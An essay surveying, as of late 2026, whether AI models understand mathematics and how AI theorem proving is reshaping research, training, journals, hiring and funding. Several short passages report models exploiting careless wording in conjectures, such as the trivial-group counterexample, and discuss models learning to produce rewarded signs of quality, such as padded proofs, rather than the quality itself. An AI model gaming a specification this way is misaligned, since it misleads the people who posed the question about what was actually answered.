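Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know not only whether the steps of a proof are correct but also why they come in one order rather than another, and are dissatisfied if the steps seem "engendered by caprice". *Beyond World Models* (2025) gives the example of Don Zagier's 1990 proof that every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 is a sum of two squares. Many mathematicians can easily verify the proof but struggle to understand it.

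For such a prime *p*, list all the triples of positive whole numbers with *x*² + 4*yz* = *p*. Zagier gave a rule that turns each triple into another:

$$(x,y,z)\mapsto\begin{cases}(x+2z,\ z,\ y-x-z) & \text{if } x<y-z\\ (2y-x,\ y,\ x-y+z) & \text{if } y-z<x<2y\\ (x-2y,\ x-y+z,\ y) & \text{if } x>2y.\end{cases}$$

Applying the rule twice gives back the original triple, so the rule pairs the triples, except for exactly one that it leaves unchanged. The number of triples is therefore odd. Swapping *y* and *z* also pairs triples, but because their number is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged, and that triple has *y* = *z*. It gives *p* = *x*² + (2*y*)². For *p* = 13 the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1), and the last gives 13 = 3² + 2².

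Each step is easy to check, but the rule looks arbitrary. Mathematicians later found a picture that explains it. A square with sides of length *x* has four *y*-by-*z* rectangles attached to it like the sails of a windmill, and the whole figure has area *p*. Every outline except one, a cross, can be cut into a windmill in exactly two ways, and Zagier's rule swaps them.

Hamami and Morris argue in *Understanding in mathematics* (2024) that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing its plan. A model would have to explain what each part of the proof is for and how someone could have thought of it. Knowing the windmill interpretation of Zagier's proof makes such an explanation possible, but checking the proof's three cases does not.

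This account has trouble with proofs that may not have had a plan. The earlier *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs* (Hamami and Morris, 2019) attributes the plan to the people who produced the proof. But thousands of agents produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and it is unclear whether any of them had a plan for the whole. The windmills suggest that this may not matter much, since readers can find a good plan for a proof after its publication, whether or not the author had the same one. A more lasting limit is that the account covers only proofs, so it doesn't apply to someone who asks a good question or invents a good definition.

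### Purposes, communities and experience

The philosopher Jessica Carter doubts that a single feature captures mathematical understanding, since people connect it with unifying results, picturing them or seeing how they work. Her *Varieties of mathematical understanding* treats it as a relation between an idealized agent and a selected part of mathematics, usually for some further purpose, such as developing new results. On this account, anyone asking whether a model understands mathematics should specify which part and for what purpose. The weakness is that almost anything would count as understanding some part of mathematics for some purpose, including a pocket calculator that adds well enough to split a bill.

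Avigad (2023), in *Varieties of mathematical understanding*, likewise distinguishes conceptual understanding from the computational kind people can get from proofs by large calculations. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) grants that some formal proofs may provide a different kind of understanding, but points out that this doesn't mean formal correctness is enough to make a proof valuable.

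Thurston's 1994 essay suggests a social account of understanding, although he did not define the term. He thought of mathematics as something a community knows together, and judged work by whether it helps people think. On this account, someone who understands a theorem can exchange reasons about it with other mathematicians, which includes answering objections, noticing what puzzles a colleague, and contributing ideas that others can use. This is a demanding test for a model that keeps no memory of earlier conversations.

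The social account is too strict for people who work in isolation. Srinivasa Ramanujan had few people to discuss his discoveries with before he wrote to Hardy in 1913, yet he clearly understood much of mathematics. The account could also exclude machines by definition, if only people can belong to the community. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product. This claim is about the purpose of mathematics, so it can't show that machines lack understanding of their own.

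Other mathematicians consider the experience of understanding essential. Gian-Carlo Rota thought mathematicians call a theorem beautiful when it enlightens them. Enayat, who follows Rota, describes long immersion in a problem until it seems to "push back" against attempts to force it into a shape. On this view, a model would need to experience seeing why a result holds, and none of its output could prove that it did. The experience is also an unreliable sign of understanding. Kempe and his readers presumably felt they understood his proof of the four colour theorem, but Heawood found the mistake eleven years later.

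### What models could do by late 2026

The evidence is strongest for finding proofs. Liu reports that OpenAI's October release came from about 4,000 attempted problems and contained 722 manuscripts on 372 families of results. About half were unverified at the time, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three for a sign error and revised fourteen. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids hand-picked successes by testing GPT models on a random sample of 200 conjectures from papers posted since February. The models offered solutions to about 60%, with counterexamples 1.3 times as common as proofs. The true success rate is probably lower, because experts did not check the solutions and some solutions exploited careless wording in the conjectures.

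Models can also find errors, but their success depends heavily on how people set them up. Liu describes a paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed in 12 rounds without finding a mistake. OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real, then found a mistake in the paper with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With GPT-6 Astra, it found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI manuscripts it examined. Liu helped develop these systems and selected the cases, but the results still suggest that models can have an ability that a plain request does not bring out. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the ability is missing.

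The models are much less reliable at explanation. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician who uses several models in research, complains in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that they spend paragraphs on elementary details and hide the key point in a turn of phrase. Tao made nearly the same complaint in August. But GPT-6 Astra helped Moshkovitz work out the purpose of one component of the Unique Games proof. This is a small part of the reconstruction that Hamami and Morris require. Models may be better at answering an expert's questions than at deciding what a reader needs to know.

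Models may also organize a proof differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results they use. AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to human proofs, and they were more likely to diverge from human proofs on more complex propositions. These habits were stable across repeated attempts and different models.

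The evidence on whether models can carry an idea to a new problem is mixed. Three systems in the First Proof test adapted Schwartz's argument about Möbius bands to a surface it did not cover. *TaoBench* (2026) tests something that sounds easier, and reports that publicly available theorem provers did much worse when problems used unfamiliar equivalents of Mathlib's definitions. For example, a Lean file might build its own whole numbers from zero and an operation that gives the next number. Someone who understands addition would soon recognize them. These were specialized provers from early 2026, so the result may not hold for the strongest general models.

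Choosing good questions takes more than producing new ones. *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote 665 problems in differential geometry. Human reviewers found that many were new to experts and worth studying, but none was comparable to the Poincaré conjecture. Few mathematicians have posed a problem that important either, so a fairer test would compare the agent's problems with those in ordinary research papers.

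*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether a model can recognize an important result. Contributors to Mathlib list the main theorems of each file. Given the statements of one listed and one unlisted theorem from the same field, Qwen2.5, a model from 2024, rated the listed one higher about 76% of the time. A simple formula based on features such as the lengths of the statement and the proof did slightly better at 78%, and the two together reached 81%. So even an older model shares some of mathematicians' taste, though sorting finished theorems is easier than deciding what to investigate.

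There is least evidence that models can make definitions and build theories. In his own work with models, Idrissi has rarely seen them develop a theory at length or pick out the results to build a paper around. Liu describes one possible exception, in which an agent system called Pharos created a framework to unify two problems. It is too early to know whether other mathematicians will find the framework useful.

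### Is generative AI ungrounded?

When Tao calls generative AI "inherently ungrounded," he is objecting to training that rewards answers for looking good. Bender and Koller had earlier made a different objection, that a model's words are not connected to anything outside language. A model could have an exact concept of a prime number and still be ungrounded in Tao's sense if its training rewarded persuasive proofs more than correct ones.

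Tao's description fits the first stage of training well, since a model learning to predict the text of proofs can do well by writing false proofs in the right style. It fits training with Lean much less well. Avigad notes that a proof assistant gives a system "a clear signal" of when it has succeeded, so it can learn without human judgment. *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes the result as proof by vibe "refereed by a compiler", and as close to how people do mathematics, with the advantage that Lean checks proofs better than they do.

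Checking shows whether a model's output is correct for the formal statement, but not whether it answers what the person who wrote the statement wanted to know. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* mentions models that refuted a conjecture about groups by using the trivial group, which has only one element, as a counterexample. Whoever posed the conjecture had presumably forgotten to exclude it. Aletheia did much the same with many of Erdős's problems. These answers were correct but did not address the intended questions, an example of the gap between a measure and its purpose that Tao warned about.

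No program can check whether an explanation is illuminating. Developers could instead reward a measurable sign of quality, but a model may learn to produce the sign without the quality. For example, Gangloff found that mathematicians tend to single out theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements, but a model rewarded for that ratio could pad its proofs.

Tao is therefore wrong about correctness if "inherently" means that no training can fix the problem, but he is right so far about explanation and interest. A better reward for explanations might be whether they enable readers to solve a related problem they could not solve before. Testing this with people would be slow and expensive. Using models as readers would be cheap, but would only show what helps models.

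### Creativity or faster search?

Baker thinks the evidence points "decisively away" from the idea that human creativity is something no machine can have. He expects AI will soon be as creative as the most creative living mathematicians, and probably more so. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) gave a more cautious assessment on 12 August, soon after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems.

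One of the ten is a colouring problem. The aim is to find the largest number of points, *n*, for which every pair can be joined by a line in one of *k* colours without making a triangle whose sides all have the same colour. You can split the points into two halves, use one colour for all the lines between the halves, and repeat inside each half with the remaining colours. This works for 2ᵏ points. A pentagon with one colour for its sides and another for its diagonals has no single-coloured triangle, so two colours work for five points instead of four. Repeating this pattern works for about 2.24ᵏ points. OpenAI's model showed that, for every fixed number *c*, the largest possible *n* exceeds *c*ᵏ once *k* is large enough. Gowers had once worked on the problem and hadn't necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

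He noticed that the most famous AI results so far were mostly examples or counterexamples. In July, for instance, Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 had refuted the Jacobian conjecture by finding a counterexample in three dimensions. The conjecture was that a map given by polynomials is reversible if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how it stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Their map meets this condition but sends different points to the same place. It was hard to find, but anyone can check it by calculation.

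Gowers doubted that models have a special gift for counterexamples, because nearly all proofs involve a search for something. To prove a statement by induction, for example, a mathematician often has to find a stronger statement that is easier to prove. He suggested instead that models benefit from knowing a lot of mathematics and being able to fail many times, which gives them an advantage when a problem can be solved by trying many ideas, none of them very original. He thought people were still better at working on one problem until they found a surprising or conceptual argument. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) similarly divides the year's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques.

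Gowers also argued that if models were better than people at everything, they would already have produced a flood of results, because they work so fast. OpenAI then released hundreds of results in October. These results don't refute his description of how models work, but the absence of a flood is no longer a reason to think that people are ahead.

In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff makes the stronger claim that models search among objects of a kind that somebody has already specified, and that searching faster will not produce a new kind. Before Alan Turing could define computation in 1936, he had to see that a clerk following rules could be a mathematical object; he was not choosing from a list of definitions. Gangloff knew of no case in which search alone had produced such a concept, but called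 the claim a bet that could lose. A new concept should be short and help prove many other results, whereas a counterexample is usually long and specific.

The Unique Games proof, released in October, is the most serious challenge to these views. Its main construction was new even to Moshkovitz, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only apply known techniques. Gangloff could reply that experts already knew they needed a code, so the model found a new code rather than a new kind of object. Gowers had said he would be impressed by methods that are surprising at first but seem natural in hindsight. The construction was surprising, but it may not seem natural in hindsight, since Moshkovitz suspects that a more natural one exists.

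Calling all this "only" search also leaves out the skill of deciding where to look, which AlphaProof's network learned in training. People also make discoveries by trying combinations of known ideas, so a search that regularly finds good combinations is creative in an ordinary sense of the word, though it has not yet produced a concept like Turing's.

### Three meanings of "human-level"

People who call a model "human-level" may be comparing it with a doctoral student, an expert or the whole profession. In May, Gowers judged that a result ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found in under two hours was worthy of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD" (quoted in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) likened the first First Proof results to finishing graduate school. Both comparisons are about the quality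 of the proofs, but a doctoral student also spends years learning which problems are worth attempting, and remembers what those years taught.

By the autumn, models had solved problems that had defeated leading experts, so they had surpassed many experts at proving theorems. But an expert also judges other people's work, knows which questions matter in a field and can explain why. Models are uneven at these tasks, and even how well they prove theorems depends on how people organize the work. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra, guided by an expert, failed to find a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry known as the Hartshorne conjecture. Pharos, which uses the same model in a team of agents, found one in 20 hours. Baker had dozens of problems in his notebooks that publicly available models could not solve in September.

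The most demanding comparison is with what mathematicians achieve together over decades. In 1837 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes if its first term and step have no common factor. Avigad and Morris traced how new ideas about algebra and sets changed the proof as mathematicians reworked it until 1927. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, contrasts a "checklist" view of progress, which counts solved problems, with a view of mathematics as open-ended and shaped by human purposes. Models do well on the checklist, but no model, and no single person, has done anything like the 90 years of work on Dirichlet's theorem.

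### How the verdict changes

The table applies each account to the evidence up to early December 2026. The second column lists the performances that matter most under each account.

| Account | Evidence that counts | Compared with a doctoral student | Compared with an expert | Compared with the community over decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | All six performances | Yes, though weak at explaining | Yes for proofs, not for theory | No |
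| Reconstructing a plan | Explaining, finding errors, carrying ideas over | Often, for short proofs | Little tested on long proofs | Does not apply, since it concerns single proofs |
| Relation to part of mathematics | Whatever the purpose requires | Yes, for solving many problems | Yes for solving, less for teaching | No, if the purpose is to build theories |
| Sharing reasons | Explaining, questions and definitions that others take up | Partly, in conversation with an expert | Not reliably | No |
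| Lived experience | None of the six is enough | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The verdict on Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis differs in almost every row. Completing the argument took a great deal of mathematical ability. Whether Claude could reconstruct the argument's plan is unknown, but an examiner could test this now by asking what each theta lift is for and what would go wrong without it. Claude has not yet given number theorists reasons they can follow, so on the social account it does not understand the proof, and neither does Alpöge. On the experiential account, Claude's case is undecided, but Alpöge does not understand the proof, since he says he has yet to master large parts of the mathematics.

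New models could change the entries for students and experts within months. The last column will change more slowly, because it can take decades to find out whether a definition or theory is good. A model might already have written down a concept that will be standard in textbooks by 2060, but nobody could recognize it as such yet.

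## What mathematicians expect for pure research, autumn 2026

New models can overturn a verdict on machine understanding within months, and forecasts for the mathematical profession have aged about as fast. In August Schneier argued that mathematicians were probably safe in the short term, because models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academics. The proofs of October and November have weakened that argument a great deal. Pagel used a Wikipedia list to count how many famous open problems fell each year. There were about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. (One of the 13 is a proposed theory of quantum gravity.)

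Most of the autumn's forecasts therefore assume that AI will soon prove theorems better than people do, if it doesn't already. They differ mainly about what society pays mathematicians for.

### Five forecasts

In early August about 40 mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to discuss what would be left for them once AI was "robustly superhuman" at research. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk there titled "The End of Mathematics". The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* describes Litt's worst case, in which AI produces so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts, and their expertise dies out. Litt considers this unlikely, but his *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) calls a future in which human understanding stalls "plausibly the default" if academic mathematics does not adapt. He attributes this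 risk to the way institutions are designed. As long as departments mainly reward new theorems and models supply them, young people have little reason to spend years learning to understand the theorems.

Two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Ken Ono, a number theorist who left academia for the AI start-up Axiom Math, told about 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley, "You might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist." Quanta Magazine reports that he also said the profession might only be very different from what they expected, and that the audience reacted angrily. His warning holds only if employers pay mathematicians mostly for work that models can take over. Ono's company benefits if people believe him, though that doesn't make him wrong.

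Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, feels both excitement and grief. In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, he recalls that his favourite activity was sitting and thinking with a blank sheet of paper, and he accepts that AI is changing this profoundly. He takes some comfort from history. Rulers and nobles once supported mathematicians, Fermat earned his living in the law, and states began to pay for pure research only from the 17th century. Barak expects the way mathematicians are supported to change again, with mathematicians still needed as teachers. He also wants people to stay in research, because nobody can predict which curiosity-driven work will prove useful. The history is less reassuring about how many mathematicians there will be, since patrons and day jobs supported far fewer than universities do now.

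Baker expects mathematicians to become curators and facilitators of knowledge instead of its main creators. Some would manage AI systems, making mathematics more like a laboratory science, while others would digest and explain what the systems find, making it more like a liberal art. He thinks good teaching and exposition will matter more, and that research ability alone will no longer be enough. But models may also learn to explain well, which would weaken this forecast because a curator's main skill would no longer be scarce either.

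Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford organized a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October. More than 300 people attended in person, and Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026) reports that over 750 more attended online. Green opened by saying he saw "the potential for a golden age of mathematics", but added that much of what mathematicians value is under threat. The Society later published a summary note. Number 10's blog post *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026) quotes the Society as saying that the note reflects a range of views, so the meeting did not endorse a single forecast.

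Etingof and Gerovitch, both at MIT, make a fuller case for optimism in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026). They expect AI to uncover a large amount of highly interesting mathematics soon. They think society will still want people to set priorities among questions, teach, apply results and work on AI safety. They point out that society has long supported pure mathematics because it values knowledge, and they see no reason for that support to end when AI takes part.

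The table lists what each forecast assumes. Litt and Ono did not state explicitly what society pays for, so their entries in the last column are inferred from their predictions.

| Forecast | Assumption about AI | Assumption about what society pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Litt's worst case: expertise disappears | Soon superhuman at most or all of mathematics | New results, whatever their source |
| Ono: the profession may not exist | Will transform the job before today's students start it | Mostly work that models can do |
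| Barak: new roles, with real losses | Makes major contributions, which people can still follow | Education, and research with unpredictable uses |
| Baker: curators and explainers | Soon as creative as the best mathematicians, or more so | Teaching, explaining and preserving knowledge |
| Etingof and Gerovitch: an exciting new age | Will find a great deal of interesting mathematics | Teaching, culture, applications and knowledge for its own sake |

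### Would anyone pay for expertise?

Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich tested the gloomiest forecast by granting its main premise. Koberda and Kontorovich's *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) is a written conversation in which Kontorovich argues roughly as follows:

1. Suppose AI alone can solve any problem that a person and AI could solve together.
2. People who can think deeply and at length will still lead richer lives, though not necessarily in money.
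3. Studying pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to think like that.
4. Most people who want to learn deep mathematics want to learn it from other people.
5. So there will still be demand for human experts, and for institutions that train them.

Kontorovich does not believe the first premise is true now or will be in the foreseeable future. He is even willing to suppose that all outside funding for human research disappears. His main evidence for the fourth premise is how unpopular remote lessons were during the COVID pandemic, though those had human teachers.

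Koberda doubts several steps of the argument. He suggests that an AI that can do everything might also become better company than most people, and that in a world where AI has already explored every intellectual path, people might find pleasanter ways to enrich their lives than mathematics. He would rather start from the principle that people must keep enough understanding to judge what machines do. He and Kontorovich also disagree about timing. Kontorovich expects universities that close their mathematics departments to do worse than those that keep them, and other universities to learn from this. Koberda fears that this could take decades, long enough to break the chain of teachers and students.

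A bigger gap is that the argument shows there will be some demand, but not how much. A few hundred professors might be enough to teach everyone who wants to learn deep mathematics from a person. Kontorovich expects demand for mathematicians to rise, but he leaves that out of the argument.

### Do students need the struggle?

Baker quotes a colleague, Josephine Yu, who wrote that graduate students "need time and space to struggle" and that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation". The mutilated chessboard may illustrate her point. A student who spends an hour trying to cover the board with dominoes may notice that the two leftover squares always have the same colour. If the student asks a model instead, they will get the colouring argument in seconds and may understand it perfectly, but will have had no practice in noticing such things.

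People can understand a known result without repeating the struggle that produced it. Barak observes that universities routinely teach undergraduates quantum mechanics, which rests on centuries of work by outstanding scientists. Struggle probably matters more for learning to work on unanswered questions and to tell whether an answer is right.

The evidence about students comes mostly from teachers' impressions. At the July congress, Kontorovich told Quanta Magazine that test scores now have two peaks. He said that students who ask AI about points that confuse them do well, while those who have it do their homework fail. He compared the second group to people who lift weights at the gym with a forklift. He gave no figures, and better students may simply be more likely to use AI to clear up confusion. In the same discussion, Ravi Vakil worried that many bright students would think they understood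 something when they didn't.

Several mathematicians have proposed changes to doctoral training:

- *Separate modes of work.* Koberda and Kontorovich discuss an idea that is gaining support, to train students both without AI and with it. Supervisors could then see which skills a student has and which the student has handed over.
- *New things to assess.* A good thesis used to show that a student could do research. Koberda's essay *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) calls it a "reasonably reliable proxy" for the abilities a mathematician needs. David Glickenstein proposes in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) that programmes assess mathematical judgment explicitly, and that students take responsibility for their mathematics whatever tools they use.
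- *More questioning.* Kontorovich wants students to learn a great deal of mathematics and get used to defending it aloud. He would not spend course time on how to prompt a model, which he thinks students will pick up anyway.
- *Solidarity.* Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, advises students to keep to proven ways of learning, share ideas with other people and organize with their fellow students.

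A group of symplectic geometers goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), writing that mathematicians must remain the sole judges of whether a result is interesting. This is a rule about who ought to decide, so it would apply even if models became excellent at judging this.

The most prominent attempt to reform doctoral programmes was a summit held by Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) on 17 and 18 September. Its 24 participants, who included Litt and Vakil, heard from a panel of graduate students and postdocs. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) presents their recommendations as a starting point for discussion in each department, not a common standard. CMSA held a second summit in October, on research, which produced advice that departments can act on immediately,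 much of it about hiring.

### Journals under a flood of papers

In September 2025 Litt counted about 12 preprints on the main mathematics server whose titles or abstracts mentioned the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. In March he told Science Friday in *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026) that, as far as he could tell, 11 of them were AI-generated nonsense. His sample covers one month and one problem with a million-dollar prize, so it is weak evidence about mathematical papers in general. Other evidence about the volume of AI-generated claims is largely anecdotal. Vakil, for example, said he gets such claims by email and does not intend to check them.

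Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University suggested in the same programme that mathematicians should hold a model's proof to a higher standard than a person's. Mathematicians don't post a proof unless they believe it, whereas a model has no such commitment. If a model's proof is too hard for people to follow, she said, there is an argument for throwing it away and asking for a formal version. A computer could then check the proof, but a referee would still have to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the result is new and whether it matters.

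Referees could also use models. *Hostages* (2026) argues that people can't feasibly referee AI-written papers without AI, although some editorial boards recommend doing so. Its argument from the volume of papers is strong, but a model's approval is not enough, since three leading models missed the mistake in the paper on the Manin constant.

Baker sits on several editorial boards and sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics alone, however much of it came from AI. This makes sense for readers, who can use a theorem equally well whether a person or an AI proved it. It also spares editors from guessing how an author worked. But it gives editors no way to reduce the number of submissions, and someone else has to assess the author's ability. Tao's rule about expert-level talks would help with both problems if journals had time to enforce it.

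Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from the October summit, recommends repositories for AI-generated results and separate venues for high-quality exposition. It says papers that use a result should cite the account that most helps the reader, even if it was not the first. Large collaborations could list each person's role, such as investigation, validation or writing, as laboratory sciences do. Where roles are unclear, every author should understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for it. The report adds that neither a formal check nor an AI check replaces that responsibility. Brune and van Erven's *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (2026), a Dutch draft for discussion, also says people should remain responsible for understanding a result and judging its value.

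### Hiring when anyone can have a theorem

Hiring committees have relied on papers as evidence of ability, and AI undermines this. Suppose 60 out of 100 strong candidates have an excellent paper, but only 3 out of 100 weak ones do. If a committee sees equal numbers of strong and weak candidates, an excellent paper comes from a strong one 60 times out of 63, or 95% of the time. Now suppose models raise those numbers to 90 and 80. An excellent paper then comes from a strong candidate only 90 times out of 170, or 53% of the time. The papers may be just as good as before, but having one is almost no evidence that a candidate is strong.

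Kontorovich's solution is to question people. Absorbing a difficult piece of mathematics takes three to five years, he says, but an audience can tell within three to five minutes of a job talk if someone hasn't done it. Etingof and Gerovitch would similarly give more weight to sustained interaction, including talks, discussion, mentoring and joint work. They want to replace an "ownership culture", in which careers depend on who proved what first.

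Koberda and Kontorovich both see the danger that oral tests favour native speakers and people who are confident, charming or good-looking. Koberda also fears that a few people would become arbiters of "taste", and says he has only vague remedies, such as transparent standards and several evaluators. Kontorovich expects departments that hire for the wrong reasons to fall in the rankings. That would help little if other departments had the same prejudices.

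The October summit proposed that hiring committees also credit new questions, formal libraries, good exposition, community leadership and turning verified AI proofs into readable mathematics. Candidates might submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate. During the transition, departments might also accept research statements that omit future plans, presumably because a model could solve a candidate's chosen problem before the interview. The report says that many of its proposed changes may temporarily mean more work for faculty.

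Prizes are harder to adapt than hiring, because a hiring committee can question a candidate for a day, while many prizes honour a particular result. A prize for the forced Navier–Stokes proof might go to OpenAI's researchers or to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy the proof used. Committees could avoid this problem by rewarding explanation instead, but that would honour a different achievement.

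Figures on how AI has affected jobs seem to be lacking, and in early December it was too soon to know the outcome of the first full hiring season since the Navier–Stokes proof. The available evidence is about how people feel. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) collects anonymous responses from over 260 early-career mathematicians at almost 60 institutions. The three, all at MIT, wanted to hear from the people with most at stake, after Fields medallists, companies and established professors had dominated the debate. Such a survey can record fears about the job market but cannot show whether there are fewer jobs.

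Coda Story quotes Tasmin Chu, a PhD student at the California Institute of Technology, who wrote in August that language models "pose an existential threat to the mathematical community". Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in July and announced at the ceremony that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that he encouraged students to engage with AI and keep learning, but doubted that the profession would survive in its present form.

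### Access to models and money for people

Pure mathematicians used to need little more than pen and paper. Now access to AI also matters, though how much depends on the problem. Most departments could afford what GPT-5.5 Pro cost in the second First Proof test, but not the millions of dollars that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost. That proof also used a model that nobody outside the company could run. If companies keep their strongest models to themselves, they also decide which famous problems those models are used on.

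Mathematicians have suggested several ways to narrow the gap, though none would give a university department the equivalent of OpenAI's 10,000 agents. Kontorovich is on a team building open models for mathematics, which he says are behind the commercial ones but catching up. *Hostages* recommends that departments install their own models and train them on local information. Tao's *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026) quotes a report by Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences that includes access to AI, skills and independent verification among its priorities. The October summit at Harvard also called for the community to preserve ways of contributing that don't depend on AI.

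Vakil worries more about funding for people. He told the July congress that AI was serving as a "Trojan horse for anti-intellectualism", a pretext for cutting graduate funding, jobs and summer research programmes for undergraduates. He said the cuts were already happening and the reasons given for them made no sense. If he is right, better evidence about what models can and can't do would not stop someone who wanted to cut budgets anyway.

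The available numbers fit Vakil's claim that cuts are under way, but they don't show the motive. Harris wrote in June that the United States had lost 200 mathematics PhDs this year to cuts in graduate programmes. Saunders (2026), in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, cites a National Science Foundation count of about 2,000 US doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics. The loss is roughly a tenth of that, though the share of places lost is probably smaller, because some students who take up places never finish. Koberda gives the example of the University of Chicago, which considered replacing much of its foreign-language teaching with ChatGPT. It apparently did not go ahead.

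Funding from endowments is safer. Etingof and Gerovitch note that it supports a noticeable share of positions in academic mathematics, and that universities generally can't spend it on anything else. They also expect high costs and institutional inertia to slow the effects of AI. But endowed posts mostly protect established professors at rich universities, while Vakil's examples of cuts mostly affect people early in their careers.

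### What chess can and cannot show

Baker says people will go on doing mathematics for the same reason they still play chess, and Barak notes that chess is thriving. Computers have beaten the best players for decades, so the popularity of chess is good evidence that people can enjoy a difficult activity that machines do better, but much weaker evidence that anyone will pay them to do it.

Professional chess players earn money from prizes, sponsors and online audiences because many people want to watch them. A game lasts a few hours and has a winner, and amateurs can follow much of it. Research on a theorem can take years, and perhaps a few dozen people can follow the details. The Royal Society meeting drew 750 people online, and hundreds came to hear Jack Thorne on the Riemann hypothesis, but chess audiences are far larger. Ticket sales could not support a research profession.

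The same difficulty affects a comparison with concert pianists from a Quanta article, which Goforth quotes in *Mathematics may shift to more closely resemble the humanities because of AI*. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician who moved to OpenAI, recalled a colleague's prediction that mathematicians would be like pianists, who perform other people's compositions and still draw audiences. The article also compares mathematicians to members of English departments, who mostly study literature without writing it. The second comparison is closer to how universities work, because students and the state pay literary critics, who don't need an audience.

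Chess also protects human players by banning computers during games. The mathematician Max Weinreich wants similar protection for mathematicians. He calls for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", with some jobs reserved for mathematicians who avoid AI and more credit towards promotion for AI-free papers. An arbiter can enforce the chess ban by searching players and watching them for an afternoon, but nobody can supervise a mathematician for three years. Barak also asks whether an AI-free paper could cite a theorem that AI had proved. Forbidding such citations would force authors to ignore an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while allowing them would let AI-free papers depend on AI.

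Partnership between people and machines may not last either. Kontorovich recalls that early "centaur" chess tournaments matched teams of one person and one computer. The computers soon became so strong that a team tended to lose when the person overruled the computer's move, and such tournaments became rare. But unlike chess players, whose aim is fixed, mathematicians can choose new questions. A person might therefore still contribute by wanting to know something, even if they add nothing to the proof.

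Coaching is the part of the chess economy most like a mathematics department. Players still pay human coaches even though a free program plays better than any of them, which supports Kontorovich's premise that people like to learn from people. But chess pupils want to get better at chess, while many mathematics students take the courses only because other degrees require them. This is why Avigad fears that mathematics departments could lose their support.
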